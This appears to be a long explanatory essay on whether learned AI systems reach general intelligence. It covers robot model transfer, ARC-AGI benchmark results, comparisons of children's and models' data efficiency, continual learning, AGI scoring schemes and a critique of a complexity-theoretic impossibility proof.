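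The same article reports π0.7's best evidence of transfer: the model folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate on a two-armed industrial robot for which Physical Intelligence had collected no folding data. Experienced human operators did about as well when they first tried to fold shirts with that robot. The model had already learned folding from other robots, so the result shows that it can transfer a skill between bodies, not that it can invent a new one.

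### How much comes from pretraining, and how much from practice?

Comparing finished systems can't settle this question, because they differ in size, robot data and pretraining all at once. Ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one ingredient and keep the rest, are more useful, but so far their results conflict.

Fu and colleagues found almost no benefit from watching. When they used a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 instead of the encoder they had trained from scratch, real-robot success rose from 33.3% to 35.6%, a difference of two trials in 90. On four simulated tasks, the encoder trained for the job scored 86.7%, compared with 79.0% for frozen DINOv2 features.

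In *V-JEPA Policy*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a large difference between two versions of their system. Both use a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder, a predictor of future representations, and a network that uses the predictor to generate actions. The researchers trained one version only on demonstrations of the test tasks. For the other, they first trained the predictor on Droid videos with written instructions but no record of the robot's actions.

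| Test | Demonstrations only | Predictor pretrained on video |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (simulated, familiar conditions) | 97.3% | 98.7% |
| LIBERO-Plus (simulated, changed conditions) | 79.3% | 91.5% |
| RoboCasa-GR1 (simulated humanoid) | 50.9% | 55.6% |
| Two tasks on a real two-armed robot | 45% | 80% |

Extra practice on the test tasks was no substitute. Much longer training on the same demonstrations raised the LIBERO-Plus score only to 81.6%.

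The difference between the first two rows may explain part of the disagreement. Demonstrations alone are nearly enough in familiar conditions, and pretraining matters more when something changes. Fu and colleagues left unfamiliar objects and camera angles to future work, so pretraining had less opportunity to help in their tests. The two studies also varied different components. Fu and colleagues replaced the encoder, while Zhang and colleagues used a pretrained encoder in both versions and changed only the predictor.

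Some of the benefit came from language. The largest gain on LIBERO-Plus was for reworded instructions, with success rising from 64.9% to 94.6%, while success under different lighting hardly changed. The pretraining videos also showed robots at work, so they were much closer to the final task than cooking videos on YouTube. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a robot can learn from recordings without action labels, but weaker evidence that it can learn from ordinary video.

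What the encoder learned to predict also affected performance. Zhang and colleagues tried several pretrained encoders in the same system. On LIBERO-Plus, V-JEPA 2.1 scored 79.3%, DINOv2 67.0% and an encoder trained to reconstruct pixels 46.4%. These results support LeCun's case for predicting representations. They don't rule out the alternative, because a rival system built on a complete image-editing model scored 83.1%.

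Pretraining on actions can still make a large difference. On the same real robot, PRTS, a 5-billion-parameter model pretrained on recordings with actions, succeeded in 39 of 40 trials, while the best V-JEPA Policy succeeded in 32. But π0.5, which was also pretrained on actions, succeeded in only 27, so more robot data doesn't guarantee better performance.

A clean test of how much web pretraining helps models that start from a language model would train the same network on the same robot data twice, once from web-trained weights and once from scratch. The results above suggest that web pretraining should help most with unfamiliar objects and wording, and least with the force and timing of a grip, which captions and web pages rarely describe.

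### From set tasks to household work

The most impressive success rate for a working robot is 96%, from humanoid robots running Gemini Robotics 2.5 in Mercedes-Benz factories. The robots took car parts from shared containers and laid them out in trays in the order needed for a particular car, according to kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5*. They worked without human control, but this is one repetitive job in a building designed for it. If 96% is the rate per part, a robot that handles 500 parts in a shift gets about 20 wrong. According to UA.News, DeepMind's Carolina Parada said that developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in particular situations and a broad range of tasks.

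Household tasks require both, over long sequences of steps. Errors can build up, as they can in a long written answer, but a language model can often correct its mistakes, while a robot can't undo dropping a cup.

Physical Intelligence's general model π0.7 is still far from doing chores unaided. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that it succeeded in putting a sweet potato into an air fryer 5% of the time without guidance and 95% of the time when people guided it through the task. The model could evidently make the movements but couldn't organise them without help. It also couldn't make toast from a single command.

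It is unclear how new the task was. The Decoder reports that Physical Intelligence found only two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer in its data, plus some from Droid. But one Droid video shows an arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to the test. Physical Intelligence replies that recombining familiar pieces is what it means by generalisation, and concedes that with such a large dataset, nobody can be sure which tasks are truly new.

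Physical Intelligence's product suggests that general competence is still some way off. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), which opened the company's latest models to outside developers in October, describes a service in which customers upload data and fine-tune a model for their own application. Pretraining reduces how much data they need, but they still have to collect some.

Benjamin Spiegel's claim that models of text and pictures can't solve physical problems now looks too strong in some cases. One of his examples was untying a knot, and Google has shown a humanoid robot using Gemini Robotics 2.5 to tie a bow. He could answer that the robot learned this from data about acting, which he said was missing, and that a demonstration doesn't show how the robot would handle an unfamiliar knot. Testing that would take shared benchmarks, which robotics largely lacks. The survey *World-Action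 Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) calls for benchmarks that measure safety, robustness and transfer between robots as well as task success.

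## Do these systems learn as efficiently as people?

The best models of late 2026 can learn an unfamiliar puzzle or computer game with about as little practice as a person needs. But they can do this only after training on tens of thousands of times more words than a child hears, and they usually lose what they learned about the puzzle or game when the session ends. How efficient we judge them to be therefore depends a lot on whether we compare pretraining with a childhood or with evolution.

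### Intelligence as efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence unless we know what it took to acquire. Developers can get a system to almost any level of skill by giving it enough training data or by programming in what they know about the task. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that also work on other tasks, but we can't assume the same about a chess program.

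He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out some weights and averages, each task contributes this much to a system's score:

skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knew about the task at the start, and experience is what it got from practice. Generalisation difficulty is higher when the test differs more from the practice. Suppose two systems with priors of 0.3 fully master a task with a difficulty of 0.8. If one needs 0.1 units of experience and the other needs 1.3, they score 2.0 and 0.5. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, because Chollet defines them by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs.

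Chollet offers this as a useful definition, not the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that learning efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as a sign of intelligence.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's practical test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows small grids of coloured squares before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), a puzzle typically has two to six examples, and every puzzle has a different rule.

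Here is an invented puzzle in the same style, with 0 for an empty square and other digits for colours:

| Row | Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | Test, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 3 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 4 |
| Middle | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 7 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| Bottom | 0 0 0 | 0 3 0 | 0 0 0 | 7 0 0 | 0 0 5 |

The first example fits both "move down two rows" and "fall to the bottom". In the second example, the 7 moves down only one row, so the rule must be "fall to the bottom". In the test, the 4 should stop in the middle row, on top of the 5. Neither example shows one square landing on another, so the solver has to assume that objects don't pass through each other.

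Chollet allows the puzzles to rely on assumptions like this because he thinks people are born with them. His list covers objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and basic geometry. He excludes anything people have to learn, such as words, arrows or the idea of a cat, so that nobody gains an advantage from acquired knowledge.

### From below 1% to 100%

No AI system did well on the first version of the test for about five years, until a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% in December 2024. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5%, according to *Results*, the score table of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

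ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its puzzles were harder, but at least two people had solved each one within two attempts. The foundation also runs a yearly contest with tight limits on computation. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry in 2025 scored 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, using openly available AI without an internet connection, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. GPT-6.2, which doesn't have to fit the contest's limits, scored 95.8%.

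ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is, and how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the score for each level as:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model scores 1%. The score counts only actions that change the game, so thinking doesn't lower it. People with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1% at launch.

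The table shows how quickly that changed. In the standard test, a model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. In the other version, the developer's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard test | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
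| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The latest standard scores are in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The Decoder reports in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI itself ran the July test in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%. Chollet accepted settings like OpenAI's as long as they were not developed for the test and were available to every customer.

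Preserving the reasoning seems closer to how people play, since they can remember their thoughts from one move to the next. But the foundation believes that a future general intelligence should also be able to pass the standard test.

### People and models on the same games

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public, whom the foundation had not selected for skill at puzzles. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines.

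The median covers only people who finished the level. At launch, The Decoder described a tougher baseline, the second-best of ten first-time players. If the second-best player takes 20 actions, the median player 40 and a model 30, the model scores 44% against the second-best player and 100% against the median. The choice of baseline can't explain the rise in scores since spring, though, because doubling the human action count at most quadruples a score.

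People were still much cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, which would be $139 per game even if it had covered all 135 games. The foundation paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. Most of that was for their time. The foundation estimates that the energy a brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

### What is left of the objection?

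Chollet's basic objection was that deep learning produces skills but can't deal with tasks its developers didn't prepare it for. Model failures in spring 2026 fitted this objection well. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves on the wrong rules. Claude Opus 4.7 worked out that one control turned a container and another poured paint, but never combined the two to copy the target picture. Pretraining had taught the models many games, and in these cases that knowledge hindered them.

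By September, GPT-6 Astra was writing its own shorthand for each game. One of its plans read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. This is hard to describe as recalling a memorised solution. A pretrained model can now pick up new skills from a few interactions, at least in games like these.

Chollet's definition also includes priors and experience, and on these the objection still holds. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes in a game but not the trillions of tokens it read beforehand. In 2019 Chollet wrote that systems with more built-in knowledge than people should not take this kind of test, because the comparison would be unfair. Read strictly, his rule would exclude every large language model. Most of what a model has read is of limited use in the puzzles, since knowing the capital of France doesn't help with falling squares, but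 practice at programming and logic probably does help.

Developers can also still improve a system's skill by training it on similar puzzles. Cognizant trained a model with 75 million parameters from scratch on ARC data alone. Training and testing together took about four hours on one chip. The model solved roughly 76% of the public puzzles in ARC's first version but only about 17% in the second. Its designers had also built in the two-dimensional layout of the grids. But it used so little data that it may be more efficient, in Chollet's sense, than a language model with a higher score.

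The games are also a narrow sample of what people learn. Their rules never vary by chance and each has a definite goal, which is partly why the foundation doesn't treat GPT-6 Astra's score as proof of general intelligence. The foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027, which Faisal says will require new ideas, not just known ones. Outside the games, the robot model π0.7 could rarely use an air fryer without guidance, which most adults learn to do in minutes.

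### How much does a child see?

Yann LeCun thinks the comparison with children should include everything they see, not just the words they hear. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a lecture at Harvard, estimates that a child is awake for 16,000 hours in the first four years and has 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about 10 bytes a second:

2 million × 10 bytes × 57.6 million seconds ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

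A language model trained on 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each receives 2 × 10¹³ bytes of data. LeCun concluded that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than that. Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) that he was still making this comparison in July of that year.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate per fibre. In later talks LeCun has used about 1 byte a second, which makes the total rate 2 megabytes a second and the four-year total about 10¹⁴ bytes, equivalent to 29 trillion tokens of text at four bytes each. If training sets kept growing at the rate Villalobos and colleagues found, the largest passed that size by 2026. The lower assumed rate and larger training sets would then have eliminated the child's fiftyfold advantage, without any new findings about children.

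LeCun infers from the comparison that machines can't reach human-level intelligence by training on text alone. But a byte of vision can carry much less new information than a byte of text. A child who stares at a cup on a table for ten minutes receives 1.2 gigabytes at the lower rate, as much data as 300 million tokens of text, but learns very little from it.

LeCun's defenders reasonably answer that self-supervised learning needs redundancy, because a network can predict a hidden part of the data only if the rest contains information about it. The retina also compresses visual information before sending it to the brain, so the estimate already leaves out some of the repetition. Visual data is therefore still useful, but its redundancy makes the number of bytes a poor measure of how much there is to learn from it.

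Blind children are a more direct test. They receive almost none of this visual data but still acquire language and ordinary concepts. In *Language and Experience* (1985), Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl who had worked out a sensible meaning for "look". When they asked her to look up, she reached upwards, while blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads.

Blind children become generally intelligent, so a mind doesn't need 10¹⁴ bytes of vision to do so. This undermines LeCun's argument from the quantity of visual data, but it doesn't show that text is enough, because blind children touch and hear things, move around and talk to people who respond. A better argument for LeCun's position is that observation and action contain information that text lacks.

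### Training on what a child sees and hears

Researchers can test how much a model can learn from the data alone by training it on roughly what a child sees and hears. In *Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of video from a camera that one boy wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They paired about 600,000 frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly addressed to him, and trained a contrastive network much like CLIP to match frames with utterances.

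They then gave the network a word, such as "ball", and four frames to choose from. It chose correctly 61.6% of the time across 22 words, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, which had learned from hundreds of times more images, scored 66.7%. When the team shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched the frames, accuracy fell to about chance, so the network had learned from words and images occurring together.

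This result is impressive for a network that had no built-in knowledge of language and learned from about 1% of a child's waking hours. But the test frames came from the same child's surroundings. Accuracy was only 34.7% on isolated pictures of 64 kinds of object against plain backgrounds. The network also learned nothing about building sentences, and people had to transcribe the speech for it.

In the BabyLM contest, entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, about what a child has heard by early adolescence. The 10 trillion tokens on LeCun's slide are about 7.5 trillion words, or 75,000 times the contest's limit. The best entry in the 2024 round, GPT-BERT, combined next-token prediction with filling in masked words. It rated the grammatical sentence in a pair as more likely about 86% of the time, but scored about 58% on a test of basic world knowledge where guessing gives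 50%.

Models seem able to learn grammar from an amount of text comparable to the language a person encounters, but they seem much less able to learn about the world from it. This fits the view that children get such knowledge from sources other than text. However, no entry in the 2024 track that combined text with pictures beat the organisers' baseline models, so adding images did not easily solve the problem. Scores also rose with the amount of computation, so some of the progress came from training on the same words more times. The 2025 rules added a track in which a model could learn by interacting with a teacher.

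*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* tested whether a model learns more about physics from video of a child's point of view than from internet video. It trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three children aged 6 to 32 months, then measured the model's prediction error on the impossible events in IntPhys 2.

| Model | Training video | Accuracy |
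|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's cameras | 50% |
| VideoMAE, which reconstructs pixels | The same recordings | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | More than 1.73 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |

The paper concludes that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough, and suggests adding records of the child's own movements, which these recordings lack.

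Data on movement may well help, but this experiment can't show that it is what's missing. Every model scored close to chance, so the test was too hard to reveal whether one kind of data is better than another. The recordings also covered only about 160 hours per child, a tiny fraction of a real childhood. The results do show that thousands of times more internet video made no visible difference on this test.

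### What lasts after training

A language model learns on different timescales, and its efficiency varies greatly between them. Pretraining changes its weights slowly, over trillions of tokens. The model learns from its prompt very quickly, sometimes from only a few examples or moves, but this leaves the weights unchanged. Once GPT-6 Astra finishes a game and its notes are gone, it is as inexperienced as it was before playing, whereas a person remembers some of the game the next day.

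Continual learning would let a model keep learning new skills after deployment without losing old ones. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which adjusting the weights for a new fact damages what they already encode. This can happen because the same weights store many things. It matters less during pretraining, because the data are mixed and every subject keeps reappearing.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues reduced forgetting by adding a large table of memory slots to a model. Each token uses only a few slots, and training updates only the slots that the new text uses much more than ordinary text does. After the model learned new facts, its score on older questions fell by 11%. The score fell by 89% with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights and by 71% with a popular lighter method.

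*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues, had a model write its own study notes on a passage and then train on them. Reinforcement learning rewarded notes that led to better answers when the model was later questioned without the passage. Accuracy rose to 47.0%, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as the model trained on more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

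Both experiments used small models and mostly taught them facts. Learning a trade over months, as an apprentice does, is much harder, and neither experiment tested anything close to it.

Developers can avoid changing the weights by storing experience outside the model. Faisal reports that the winning paper in the 2026 ARC contest, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, gives a model a full record of what it has seen and done, which it can search with code. In another set-up, GPT-6 Astra wrote itself a small library of programs for finding routes, fighting and predicting the guards' patrols in a maze game. Saved files like these can outlast a session, and people can read and correct them. They work less well for anything hard to write down, such as how firmly to hold a wet cup.

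### Built in, evolved or pretrained?

People may learn quickly because they start with some knowledge. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants are born with "core knowledge" of objects, agents, number and space, and Chollet took his list of permitted assumptions from this theory. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), by Brenden Lake, Joshua Tenenbaum and others, argues that people have simple theories of physics and of other minds from early in life, and that they then learn by building causal models, not just by finding patterns. On this view, the mind contains something like a game's physics engine, which runs rough simulations of what will happen next.

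The best evidence that built-in structure lets a system learn from less data comes from handwriting. In 2015 Lake, Tenenbaum and Ruslan Salakhutdinov built a program that assumes people draw characters as sequences of strokes. After seeing one example of an unfamiliar character, it picked out another example from 20 candidates with an error rate of 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people. But the researchers supplied the idea of strokes, which helps only with things that people draw.

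Human learning also gets worse when its built-in structure doesn't fit the task. Chollet points out that people are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points, which resembles ordinary navigation, but do worse than a very simple rule when they have to find the longest route.

Defenders of pretraining can accept all this and reply that the structure people are born with also had to be acquired, through evolution. If a newborn's expectations about objects come from hundreds of millions of years of trial and error, then pretraining should be compared with evolution plus childhood, and learning from a prompt with what an adult learns in an afternoon. The same reply applies to LeCun's example of a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours, because the teenager has already spent 17 years learning about space, objects and other people.

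The analogy between pretraining and evolution is limited because, as Chollet noted in 2019, evolution passes on very little information, and only about things that stay the same for a very long time. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, nearly 200 times as much, and they include Wikipedia-style facts that no animal inherits. Pretraining therefore supplies far more than a starting structure. What evolution passes on also seems to make later learning more efficient than pretraining does, although nobody knows how to compare the two fairly.

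Chollet went further and argued that general AI systems should have core knowledge programmed into them. Case and Danger tried this in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* with AlexNot, a program that contains core-knowledge rules and no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each, less than 1/5,000 of the 2025 contest winner's cost. The two systems combined scored 31.53% in the contest.

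Large pretrained models have since scored three times as high as that combination, so programmed-in core knowledge is evidently not necessary for solving the puzzles. Garrido and colleagues had already argued this for simple physical scenes. But AlexNot's result suggests that such knowledge can make some puzzles extremely cheap to solve, and the largest models still compare worst with people on cost.

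## Is general intelligence already here, or out of reach by this route?

General intelligence is already here by some reasonable definitions and not by others, and nobody has proved that learning from data can't produce it. People who reach opposite conclusions often agree about what the models can do but disagree about which abilities general intelligence requires and whether it matters how a system arrives at its answers. Other disputes are factual, especially over how well the models handle unfamiliar situations and whether scaling alone would fix their weaknesses.

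### The claim that it has arrived

In a February 2026 comment in Nature, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that current language models already have general intelligence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had defended a similar view in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*.

Chen and his co-authors use a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on their comment by the philosophy blog Daily Nous, quotes their view that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but that people clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators clearly don't. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen's group wants to apply the same standard to machines.

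Erika Johnson, writing for the authors' university, describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. In a 2025 Turing test at the university, GPT-4.5 passed for human 73% of the time, much more often than the real people did. The expert level includes gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical reasoning. The highest level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. Chen's group claimed only that the models had reached the first two levels, but Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis nine months later is a plausible candidate for the third.

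This evidence is weakest on practical reasoning, because the best models still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for employees and do far worse than people on questions about everyday pictures and videos. The claim that models can do "almost all cognitive tasks" is therefore harder to defend than the claim that they perform at expert level in many fields.

Chen's group answers several objections by separating intelligence from other human traits. They argue that slow learning doesn't count against a model, because a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a year. Chollet would reject this, because he defines intelligence by the efficiency of learning. The group also argues that an oracle that only answers questions could be intelligent without goals of its own, and that a disembodied alien could be intelligent without moving.

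In a comment on the Daily Nous report, Daniel Story objects that Chen's group shifts its standard. Its definition refers to what humans can do, but when critics mention physical tasks, the group calls the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias. The group could reply that moving an arm isn't a cognitive task. That reply works for lifting a weight, but less well for working out how to use an unfamiliar air fryer, which takes both thought and movement.

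### Does it matter how a system produces its answers?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised an old objection in the same discussion. In principle, an enormous table could list a good reply to every possible conversation. The table would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent, so intelligence can't be defined by good behaviour alone.

Language models aren't tables of this kind. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens, and a model with a trillion parameters can't store a reply to each. Maudlin answers that the size of the table is irrelevant, and that language models show how small an unintelligent system with good outputs can be. His second claim assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

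His other, better argument is that inferring intelligence from behaviour means choosing the best explanation, which depends on everything we know about the system. A student's perfect answer impresses us less once we learn that the student had a phone. A language model was trained on a large part of what people have written, so many of its good answers could come from training text that resembles the question. The most useful evidence therefore comes from tasks with no answer to copy, such as proving an open conjecture or learning a game without instructions. Chen's group has more evidence of this kind now than when it wrote the comment.

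Nature also published replies. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes, because we have no alternative explanation for human thought, whereas engineers know that a language model works by statistically optimising token prediction. He thinks this mechanism explains the model's behaviour without the need for intelligence, and that proof of general intelligence would require behaviour the mechanism can't fully account for.

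The argument that a system isn't intelligent if we can explain how it works would rule out any machine that its builders understood well enough. A complete account of how neurons produce speech wouldn't show that people lack intelligence. Knowing a model's training objective is also not the same as knowing the mechanism it learned. The networks that learned to predict planetary orbits all had the same kind of objective, but some represented the force of gravity and others fitted an ellipse.

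In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that Chen's group has weakened the original meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which required robust performance across a wide range of environments. Benchmarks show much less than that, because developers can train models on similar questions. The paper also describes a study in which language models often matched people's final ratings of news sources but used different criteria. The models gave confident answers when the evidence was thin or conflicting, whereas people tended to withhold judgement.

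Researchers can test the claim about confidence, and it matters to anyone who relies on the models' answers. Some of the reply's other evidence is out of date. It dismissed AI proofs of open problems partly because obscurity had kept some of those problems unsolved, but that explanation doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis. It also said that models struggle with long tasks, but Claude Fable 5.2 has since coordinated eight days of work on an operating system. Epoch's results still support the main argument that high benchmark scores don't guarantee reliable work.

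### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) reaches an intermediate verdict by measuring how much of human ability a model has. It defines AGI as matching or exceeding the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Gary Marcus co-wrote both this paper and the Nature reply.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without using the research on human intelligence tests. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of test results, and made each of ten areas worth 10 points.

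| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Within each area, the points are divided among narrower skills. GPT-5 got all 4 points for transcribing speech and 2 of 3 for its own voice, but none for rhythm, musical judgement or distinguishing the sounds within words. In vision, it got half the points for perception and none for visual reasoning, such as mentally rotating a shape. It got none for storing memories, which includes recalling the next day what a user said. Its 4 points for retrieval were all for fluency, and it got none for accuracy because it still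 often made things up.

Vision and hearing are worth 20 points, and another 8 points for working memory depend on sounds, images or combinations of them. Even a perfect text-only model would therefore lose at least 28 points. GPT-5 earned 12 of those 28 points and GPT-4 earned none, which accounts for 12 of the 30 points separating their total scores. On this scoring, text alone can't produce general intelligence because of how general intelligence is defined, not because of any limit on what a model can learn from text.

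The weights matter a great deal too. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to give priority to breadth, but other choices are just as easy to defend. Three of the ten areas concern memory, for example, and someone could reasonably merge them into one. Applying different weights to the same results gives these totals:

| Weighting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten areas, 10% each | 27% | 57% |
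| Memory merged into one area, eight areas at 12.5% each | 29% | 65% |
| Half the weight on the three memory areas | 25% | 48% |
| Only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning | 45% | 90% |
| Only storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves the general point. For any system and any finite list of tasks:

lowest average score over all possible weightings = score on the worst task

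Anyone who claims that a system is generally intelligent because its average score exceeds some threshold has to specify which tasks count and how much weight each one gets. Otherwise, a critic can always put all the weight on the task the system does worst.

A person can also score below 100. A blind adult, for example, would lose most of the 10 points for vision but still have general intelligence. The score is more useful for finding a model's weaknesses than for deciding whether it is intelligent.

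The models tested are now old, and newer ones would probably do better on some parts. GPT-5 got no points for adaptation (working out an unstated rule from feedback), but GPT-6 Astra can do this in unfamiliar games. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, though, so further progress there, even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, would not raise the total.

Memory is harder to score because a chatbot can save notes and search them the next day without any change to its weights. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the theory of human abilities doesn't specify how to treat memory conditions in machines, how to weight the areas or how to combine them. Someone who counts saved notes as memory could give a current model several more points than someone who doesn't, for the same behaviour.

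### An attempted proof of impossibility

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that nobody can create human-like intelligence by learning from data in any realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. The argument has six steps:

1. Human thought is a form of computation, so some program could produce human behaviour.
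2. Dr Ingenia can collect perfect examples of situations and what people do in them.
3. Dr Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, to find a program of limited size.
4. The program only has to choose human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance, and the method only has to find such a program some of the time.
5. No fast method can solve a certain mathematical problem called Perfect-vs-Chance.
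6. A fast method for Dr Ingenia's task would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so no such method exists.

The standard in the fourth step is:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B is the set of possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of human-like ones. If two of eight behaviours are human-like, a program choosing at random would pick a human-like one 25% of the time. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n, the length of the situation's description, grows, but no faster than 1 divided by a fixed power of n.

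Here, a method is fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the input is strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. A 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara implies that telling these cases apart is intractable.

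The sixth step connects the two problems by running Dr Ingenia's learning method on the labelled strings and testing the resulting program on new strings. If that program does better than chance, the labels must follow a short program. If repeated attempts all fail, the labels almost certainly don't follow one. A fast learning method would therefore quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution.

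In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) finds the error in this step. Dr Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance. Those strings could follow almost any pattern, so a method that learns human behaviour could still fail on them.

He shows that the same reasoning would also rule out tasks that networks can learn. If the proof used the labels on ImageNet's photographs instead of human behaviour, it would imply that no network can learn to classify the photographs, which networks have done since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

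Ciphers show why it is hard to learn every short program from examples. A short program with a secret key can turn messages into digits that look random to anyone without the key. A fast method for learning every short program would break such ciphers, so it would not be surprising if none existed. But people can't predict a cipher's output in their heads either, so a machine doesn't need that ability to behave like them. Human behaviour has regularities that a learner can use. For example, chess moves follow rules, and natural images have a layered structure that suits certain networks.

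Defenders of the proof could reply that people can carry out almost any procedure, so their behaviour includes the hard patterns too. Guerzhoy answers that people have limited working memory and usually need pen and paper for complicated procedures. Learning may become much easier if the training data include those written steps. Deliberately leaving them out makes the task hard, but it then no longer resembles learning from people.

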